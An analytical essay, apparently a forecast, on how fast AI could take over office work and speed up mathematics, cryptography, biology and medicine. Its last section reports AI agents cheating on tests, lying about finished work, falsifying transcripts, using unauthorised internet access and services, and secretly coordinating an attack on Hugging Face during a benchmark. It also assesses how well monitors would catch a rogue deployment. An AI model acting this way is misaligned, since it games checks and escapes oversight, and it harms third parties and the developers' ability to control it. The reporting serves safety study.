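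An AI agent can work 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. At human speed, 33 to 171 million agents would therefore supply the hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Some of those hours would come when nobody needed the work or be lost to failed attempts, but agents are also often faster than people. Better software could raise the total further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power.

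A chip shortage would therefore probably not stop AI from taking over a large part of American office work in 2028, if a suitable AI existed by then. It could still make the AI expensive, because developers would want many of the same chips for research and employers worldwide would bid for the rest.

### Why people and organisations may set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, people's adoption of those products, and the wider changes to organisations and laws that follow. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A new model can be ready in months, but a dependable product takes longer, and users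 need time to learn what it is good for. Job descriptions, professional rules and legislation change last because many people have to agree on the changes.

Their central claim is that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. Their example in the later guide is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see that the delay does harm. Better computers are available, but the institutions responsible for the system have failed to coordinate its replacement.

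In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani restated the case for slow adoption, assuming much stronger AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but they still expect adoption to go only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and want research into which rules and procedures could safely change faster. Their forecast therefore depends partly on policy, because a government that took their advice would shorten the delay.

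Jobs can also survive the automation of their most visible task. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that radiology is forecast to grow for decades, despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. He doubts that this is because of some identifiable skill at which radiologists beat AI. A job may involve more than a set of tasks that an employer can hand over to AI one at a time.

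The deepest disagreement with the fast case is about how an AI becomes good enough to work like an employee. In *AI 2027*, a developer builds superintelligence in relative isolation, and the world then has to cope with it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which research and everyday use depend on each other to advance. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has exhausted what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, slow adoption also slows capability, and no lab will produce a finished remote worker in isolation. But if a superhuman AI researcher can invent a way to learn from very little experience, the developer may need only a few willing customers.

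Narayanan has become somewhat less categorical about this. The 2025 guide said the framework applied even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2026), he defended it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Many forecasts of early superintelligence depend on such a discontinuity.

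### The comparison with electricity

Both Narayanan and his critics draw on history, and the most common example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. Factories that switched to electricity early often just replaced the engine with a large motor, and gained little. The big improvement came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, stresses that the benefits of electricity came only after firms had also invested in new layouts, skills and business models.

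American factories were slow to adopt electric motors. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical drive. The share took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises the work of the economic historian Paul David. Productivity growth then accelerated by five percentage points in the 1920s. The gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy (IMF, 2025).

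An office that uses AI to write the same reports faster, for the same meetings, is like the factory with one big motor. Its owners may also keep a working procedure for years, just as factory owners kept buildings that were still sound.

Factory electrification is a weaker guide to how many years AI will take. Electricity needed generating stations, cables and new buildings, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections they need to use AI. AI can also help redesign the work it is used for, which electric motors could not do. It has spread faster so far, too. An early estimate in Narayanan's slides is that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. AI reached that share within about three years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took nearly two decades to reach a similarly small share of factory power in 1899. The two shares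 measure different things, and a quick start is little evidence of how long the reorganisation will take, but electrification's forty years looks more like an upper limit for office work than a best guess.

### Everyday use and AI companies' sales

Many people use AI at work, but mostly for a small part of it. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August 2026, one in five said they now give AI work they used to give a colleague or contractor. But by Todd's count, people used AI to help with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Narayanan's slides include an early estimate that people used AI for up to 3.5% of work hours, which translates into a labour productivity gain of less than one percentage point.

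AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected for the end of the year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has also grown, from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These figures are compatible because a survey of workers counts people, whereas revenue depends on how much each customer uses. If an engineer replaces a $20-a-month chatbot with agents that cost $200 every working day, the AI developer's revenue from that engineer rises about 200-fold, yet a survey would count one AI user both before and after. As evidence of such heavy use, Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

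Higher sales for AI developers may not raise their customers' profits, at least at first. An employee who finishes early saves the company nothing unless the company gives them other work or employs fewer people, and a company that cuts its costs may have to pass the savings on to its own customers. Employers may also be slow to trust AI with the larger jobs that would save them most. After Mythos Preview's record result on METR's tasks, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that such a record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control.

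The revenue is also small compared with the wages paid for the work AI might one day replace. The $100 billion comes from customers worldwide, while US employers alone pay more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Even if the two companies' sales rose tenfold, they would equal less than a tenth of that US total.

### How well AI does paid work

Tests based on real jobs help to explain why employers have not handed more work to AI. The Remote Labor Index, run partly by Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures the share they complete in full. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index launched in 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since.

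AI does better on work with a precise brief. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a pass rate of 45.9%, but its average score is 77.4%, so many of its failed attempts must be largely correct. An employer can profit from a nearly correct report if someone there can find and fix the faults, which takes expertise and time, as in the $60 example.

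AI's measured performance can vary greatly with the kind of task. In autumn 2025, agents were failing 97.5% of the freelance projects, but Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human professionals in GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations. Human experts judged the results without knowing who had produced them. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that models did well where the prompt contained all the context, and less well in jobs that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go with real usefulness. But the tasks are so self-contained that even a very high score would not show that AI could do the whole job.

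In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. Employers have not yet had the chance to hire an AI that meets this standard, so the slow take-up of AI so far is only weak evidence against the remote-worker argument. The argument is also untested, and the first test will be how quickly employers adopt AI once a model meets the standard.

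### The last tasks

If AI does take over most tasks, the rest can still hold back the economy. A contract that AI drafts in a minute is of no use until someone with the authority to sign it has read it. Such tasks are complements, as labour and compute may be in AI research. In a simple model, AI does a share *f* of all tasks, in unlimited quantities and for nothing, and every worker moves to the tasks that remain. Output can then rise at most by a factor of

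(1 / (1 − *f*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ, here between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, every product needs the tasks in a fixed ratio. When AI takes over half of them, workers can put twice as much time into the other half, and output doubles.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed ratio (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | Some substitution, but nobody changes tasks |
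|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

These are upper limits, and shortages of energy, materials and chips would keep real economies far below the largest of them. In GATE, Epoch AI's much larger model of AI and growth, the computing power AI needs also varies from task to task, so AI may be able to do a task long before using AI for it is worth paying for.

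The last column shows how much the gains depend on reorganising work. If AI does 90% of tasks and the workers it displaces cannot move to the remaining 10%, the ceiling on output falls from 100 times the original level to 10 times. If the tasks must also be done in a fixed ratio, output would not rise at all, because the remaining tasks would get done no faster than before.

The speed of automation matters as much for growth as the share of tasks AI can eventually do. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, going from no automation to 90% raises output tenfold. That is growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, and about 6% a year if it takes forty. If automation then stops at 90%, this source of growth ends, even if AI becomes a thousand times better at the tasks it already does. In the model, wages rise with output as long as some tasks need people, because human work is then the scarce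 input. Once AI can do every task, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI.

Some of the last knowledge tasks left to people may disappear without anyone automating them. A company might sell a standard contract that needs no individual review, or a legislature might drop the requirement for a signature. Physical work is harder to eliminate. If it made up half of all tasks and the economy needed it in a fixed ratio to knowledge work, an AI that did every office job could at most double output, and only after the office workers had retrained as builders, nurses and electricians.

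## How fast AI could advance science

Some scientific tasks hold up everything else, and some fields have far more of these tasks than others. AI can speed up a field most when researchers can check results easily, experiments take little time, and the work doesn't depend on official approval or scarce equipment.

| Work | How people check a result | Physical experiments | Approval or scarce equipment |
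|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | A computer checks each step | None | None |
| Finding weaknesses in cryptography | Run the attack, if it is practical | None | None to find a weakness, but replacing the affected software is slow |
| Finding new enzymes | Search databases, then test the enzyme in a laboratory | Cells have to grow and react | Laboratory space and skilled staff |
| Developing a drug | Compare groups of patients | Months or years of treatment | Regulators, hospitals and volunteers |

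Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly distinguishes deductive fields, which advance by logic, from inductive ones, which depend on observation. Theoretical computer science is as deductive as mathematics. Physics is less so, because it may take an experiment to choose between two theories that both make sense on paper.

### Mathematics

In May 2026 a language model solved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous open problem solved by such a model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company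 released results on 372 long-standing problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its agents.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the computing for each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the cost per result would rise about elevenfold, to between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still very little for problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

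Some of the solutions connected distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes using a favourite trick in a paper that a colleague later extended. His paper and the colleague's both appeared in the AI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Few people know enough areas of mathematics to notice such connections, so AI's ability to find them may be one reason it has progressed so fast.

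The best-known result is November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. It implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Anthropic's Claude had tried to prove it earlier in the year and failed, though Anthropic published a smaller discovery from the attempt. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, began working on it intensively with Claude on 6 October and had a proof by 16 November.

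Levent Alpöge and Claude built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge therefore chose the direction, and Claude did much of the hardest work. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had still expected a proof in 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

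Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians otherwise have to check and recheck their work by hand, and a tiny error can bring down the whole proof, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. In Lean, a small program called the kernel tests every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release, on four grounds:

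1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

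Using several checkers matters because any one can have a bug, but they are unlikely to all share the same one. Two of the checkers took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. An outside mathematician also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis itself.

Checking is harder when nobody has written a trusted formal statement of the problem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, but people have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had compared the formal statements with the originals. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal at the frontier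 of mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the record. It cannot last long on this list, since at most 68 of the problems are left and they are probably harder. But AI is not just picking off conjectures that happen to be false. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

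### Solving problems without understanding them

Many mathematicians object that a solution is only part of what they want. Bill Thurston wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding" (quoted at the start of Bessis' *The fall of the theorem economy*, 2026). In September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, argued in an open letter that AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by early October. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said of the Riemann proof that mathematics is about why something is true, and "this doesn't answer it at all" (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

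The Fields medallist James Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that at the start of December no human fully understood the proof. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians often come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, as Defector points out. If AI proves the old ones first, mathematicians will struggle less and may lose ideas that no later explanation can restore.

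How much this slows science depends on how people use a result. Mathematicians had already proved large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, by assuming a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves that form for Dirichlet L-functions, so theorems that depended only on it became unconditional without anyone having to understand the proof. But somebody has to understand a proof's methods to use them elsewhere. That may not take long, since people cut this proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 within days.

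The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to understand the ideas and apply them as well.

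Even a result about computing can be far from practical use. An October result gives a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, yet nobody has found a case where the method is faster in practice, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows as *n* becomes very large, and leaves out constant factors. Suppose the method takes 10⁹ × *n*^2.25 steps (the 10⁹ is invented). It would then be faster than the schoolbook method, which takes about *n*³ steps, only when *n* exceeds 10¹². A matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, more than all the world's computers could store.

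### Cryptography

A mathematical discovery can have immediate effects if people can use it just by running a program. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in internet cryptography. They did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods, and they had told the US government first. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

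The findings still had consequences within days. Both companies brought their move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

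Only a practical attack has this effect. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different result about the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre replied that the theoretical attack would need far more computing power than anyone could realistically get, according to therandomarchivist's *There Is No Immediate and Widespread Threat*.

Attackers gain from such a discovery sooner than defenders do, because an attacker who knows a practical method needs only a computer, while defenders have to replace software and devices across thousands of organisations. Better AI would help defenders write the replacements but could not make every bank and ministry install them. The companies' secrecy about their methods therefore gives defenders time that faster research would not.

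### Biology

Biologists can do some of their work on a computer, but the rest requires a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years. But in early October nobody knew what the new system does. To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes and test them, and how fast cells grow limits the speed of that work.

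It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

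If the Copenhagen researchers already had the result, AI brought this discovery forward by little or nothing. If people guided the search closely, the discovery is evidence that AI can be a fast assistant, not that it can work as an independent biologist. The search is impressive in either case. A team that can examine databases in a day can follow up many more hunches, although it will soon have more candidates than its laboratory can test.

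### Medicine and the bottleneck formula

Drug developers face all three obstacles. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 trials compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group of patients. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so it would come between autumn 2029 and autumn 2030. If AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, an SAR will have existed for two or three years by then.

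A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and AI makes four of them ten times faster. Those four years shrink to 0.4, the other six don't change, and the programme takes 6.4 years. The speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6.

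| Years of a ten-year programme that AI speeds up | Total time if they become ten times faster | Total time if they become instant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 years (1.6 times faster) | 6 years (1.7 times faster) |
| 7 | 3.7 years (2.7 times faster) | 3 years (3.3 times faster) |
| 9 | 1.9 years (5.3 times faster) | 1 year (10 times faster) |

In the first row, replacing a very good AI with a perfect one barely helps. A developer gains much more by finding a way to shorten another three years of the programme.

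The formula covers only how long one programme takes, but AI could also raise the share of programmes that succeed. If a company puts ten drugs through trials and one works, an AI that picks better candidates might raise that to three. If each trial still took as long as before, the first of the extra drugs would arrive years after the AI. From then on, new drugs would arrive three times as fast from the same number of trials.

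### Amodei's argument for compressed progress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for very fast progress in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI would allow biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The clock starts once such AI exists. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI can do the whole of a biologist's job. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people and directing experiments through robots or human assistants.
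2. A small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing. He guesses that there is about one a year and that together they account for more than half of all progress.
3. The supply of talent limits how often people make such discoveries.
4. AI can therefore make them at least ten times as often.
5. Clinical trials and regulation do not cancel the gain.

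The first premise describes something close to a TED-AI, so it is only as likely as that milestone is forecast to be. In support of the third, Amodei points out that the same scientists often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

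This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one great discovery tend to get better laboratories, more money and the best students, so their later successes don't come from talent alone. An idea that seems obvious in hindsight was originally among thousands of possible ideas, most of which would have failed. An AI might spot the good one sooner, but it might also have to test many of the others first.

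Even if AI makes the major discoveries ten times as often, the conclusion depends on a further assumption about the rest of biology. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress and everything else continues at its old speed. If the two halves add up, biology advances 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5, times as fast, and 50 years of progress take about nine, just inside Amodei's range. But if each discovery becomes useful only after years of ordinary work with it, the halves happen in sequence and the bottleneck formula applies. Biology then advances only 1.8 times as fast, and 50 years of progress take 27.5. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, since laboratories can work with many new tools at once but each tool takes time to produce results.

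Amodei accepts that slow experiments limit how fast AI could advance science. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is much less likely than a tenfold one, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and too many things would have to work the first time.

### Whether AI can find ways round slow experiments

Amodei expects other obstacles to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to find more ways around them over time. In the formula, the slow share, 1 − *f*, would then shrink as AI improves.

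AI could speed up research even if each experiment takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes five years because nine ideas fail before the tenth works, and each takes six months to test. An AI whose second idea works would finish in one year. It could also test several ideas at the same time, or invent a measurement that shortens a six-month experiment to a week. However, some questions are about long-term effects. To find out whether a treatment is still safe after five years, biologists have to wait five years or rely on indirect evidence.

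AI also needs data to choose good ideas. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that took experimenters roughly fifty years to work out. Many questions about the living body have no comparable record. An AI could suggest which measurements would be most useful, but people or robots would still have to make them. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* accepts that biology is not mathematics, but warns that experts have repeatedly underestimated AI in their own fields. In October the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it took weeks. That is good reason to distrust confident claims that AI cannot design a drug or a protein. It tells us much less about how long a trial will take, because Tao misjudged how hard it would be to think of a proof.

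Amodei's answer on trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. Let *d* be a drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation between patients. With the usual standards of evidence, a trial needs roughly

patients in each group = 16 / *d*²

A trial of a weak drug with an effect size (*d*) of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug with a *d* of 0.8 needs only 25. If AI designs drugs that work four times as well, doctors can establish the benefit with a sixteenth as many patients.

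Safety does not become easier to establish in the same way. However well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If the side effect takes two years to appear, they also have to follow those people for that long. Regulators could approve a very effective drug sooner and watch for rare harms afterwards, but an AI's confidence might not persuade them to take that risk.

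Amodei also cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised in under a year. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time until December. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in, which shows that institutions can move much faster when they want to. The trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. Lung scarring worsens over months and years, so neither money nor a faster regulator could have given the rentosertib trial a result that soon.

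## Misbehaviour before release

An AI that drafts contracts or designs drugs for customers will usually have worked for weeks or months inside the company that built it. Misbehaviour at that stage can be anything from cheating on a test to sabotaging the next model. Its cost depends on five things:

- how likely the AI is to misbehave
- how likely it is that nobody notices in time
- how far the damage reaches
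- whether later models inherit the fault
- whether people can undo the damage

This list organises the evidence but is not an established formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a similar breakdown. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that breakdown multiplies the chance of a problem by the harm expected if it occurs and the share of that harm safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts.

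An AI that can do more damage is probably also better at hiding it, so multiplying the average damage by the average chance of escaping notice can give too low an estimate. As an invented example, suppose a company has a weak model that could do 1 unit of damage and would escape notice 1% of the time, and a strong one that could do 100 units and would escape notice half the time. Multiplying the averages gives about 13 units per model, but the true average is about 25, nearly all of it from the strong model.

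The table gives a rough assessment of three early stages:

| | Training and testing | Ordinary internal work | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | High on very hard or impossible tasks | Lower, because most tasks are feasible | Uncertain, because success is often hard to define |
| Chance of going unnoticed | High if nobody monitors the runs | Moderate for one action, low for a long series | High where no test can settle whether the work is good |
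| Reach | The test environment, unless the AI gets out | Whatever the employee's account can reach | Every model built with the flawed code, data or methods |
| Inheritance | Training can strengthen the behaviour | Unlikely | Possible |
| Reversibility | The developer can discard the model | Staff can usually restore files and revoke access | Hard once people rely on the successors |

### Training and testing

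Models cheat partly because reinforcement learning rewards any cheating that the checker misses. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a model that had to speed up a program and instead disabled the timer. Such behaviour is much more common on very hard tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one difficult programming task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible one 29% of the time, up from 7% for its predecessor.

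Some faults come from the data rather than the scoring. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

A developer that finds misbehaviour before release may lose little but time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. OpenAI would have lost more time if GPT-6.1 Astra had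 already done much of the work on its successors, because the company would have had to check that work too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of serious misbehaviour before release happened in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private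 data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents had already worked out the hidden codes by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

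The attack took place during testing, but its causes went back to training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents searched their surroundings for hidden files and test code more and more often, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the tests continued, even after a second alert on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI had not been running its usual monitors on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the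 breach, but this comparison favours the system because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from the attack.

The incident disrupted OpenAI's work much more than a failed test normally would. The company quarantined the research model and moved staff to security and alignment work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. In late August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customers. Engineers could revoke stolen credentials and rebuild servers, but they could not make the private data secret again.

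Opinions differ on how alarming this is. The agents had fewer safeguards than a released product. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise computer systems in the same kind of task, adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions reduced the rate, in at least one case by a factor of more than 100. Some agents also refused to join the attack, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active at the height of the attack took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

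The three researchers who carried out the independent investigation spent only six days in total at OpenAI, but they had over a thousand full transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, which agents had produced while looking for ways to fool the scorer. Investigators of a future incident may not be able to trust such records. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems.

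Anthropic also missed a problem similar to OpenAI's. Zvi reports that after the attack, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that in one of them its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three cases, they hacked real websites.

### Ordinary work inside the company

Once a model passes its tests, staff use it to write code, search documents and run routine jobs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how much harm AI agents used in this way could do at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

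Developers usually limit how much computing an agent may use, so an agent under pressure to finish a task has a reason to look for more. Wiblin describes a test in which Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noticed that the scorer checked only the results, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent used at work often has the same access as the employee who started it. Researchers have found gaps in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors.

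The damage in early 2026 was limited mainly by the agents' poor judgement. An agent has to avoid notice at every step to stay hidden, and one with a 95% chance of doing so at each of 50 steps has only an 8% chance of getting through all of them. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, estimated that a real one would be caught within days or at most weeks, and that staff could then reverse most of what it had done. Models were also bad at open-ended work. When testers gave Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could, it made nothing in any of four attempts.

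This protection could weaken quickly. If the chance of avoiding notice at each step rises from 95% to 99.5%, the chance of getting through all 50 steps unnoticed rises from 8% to 78%. These figures assume the steps are independent, which they are not really, but the overall chance would still rise. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, and much stronger models have come out since.

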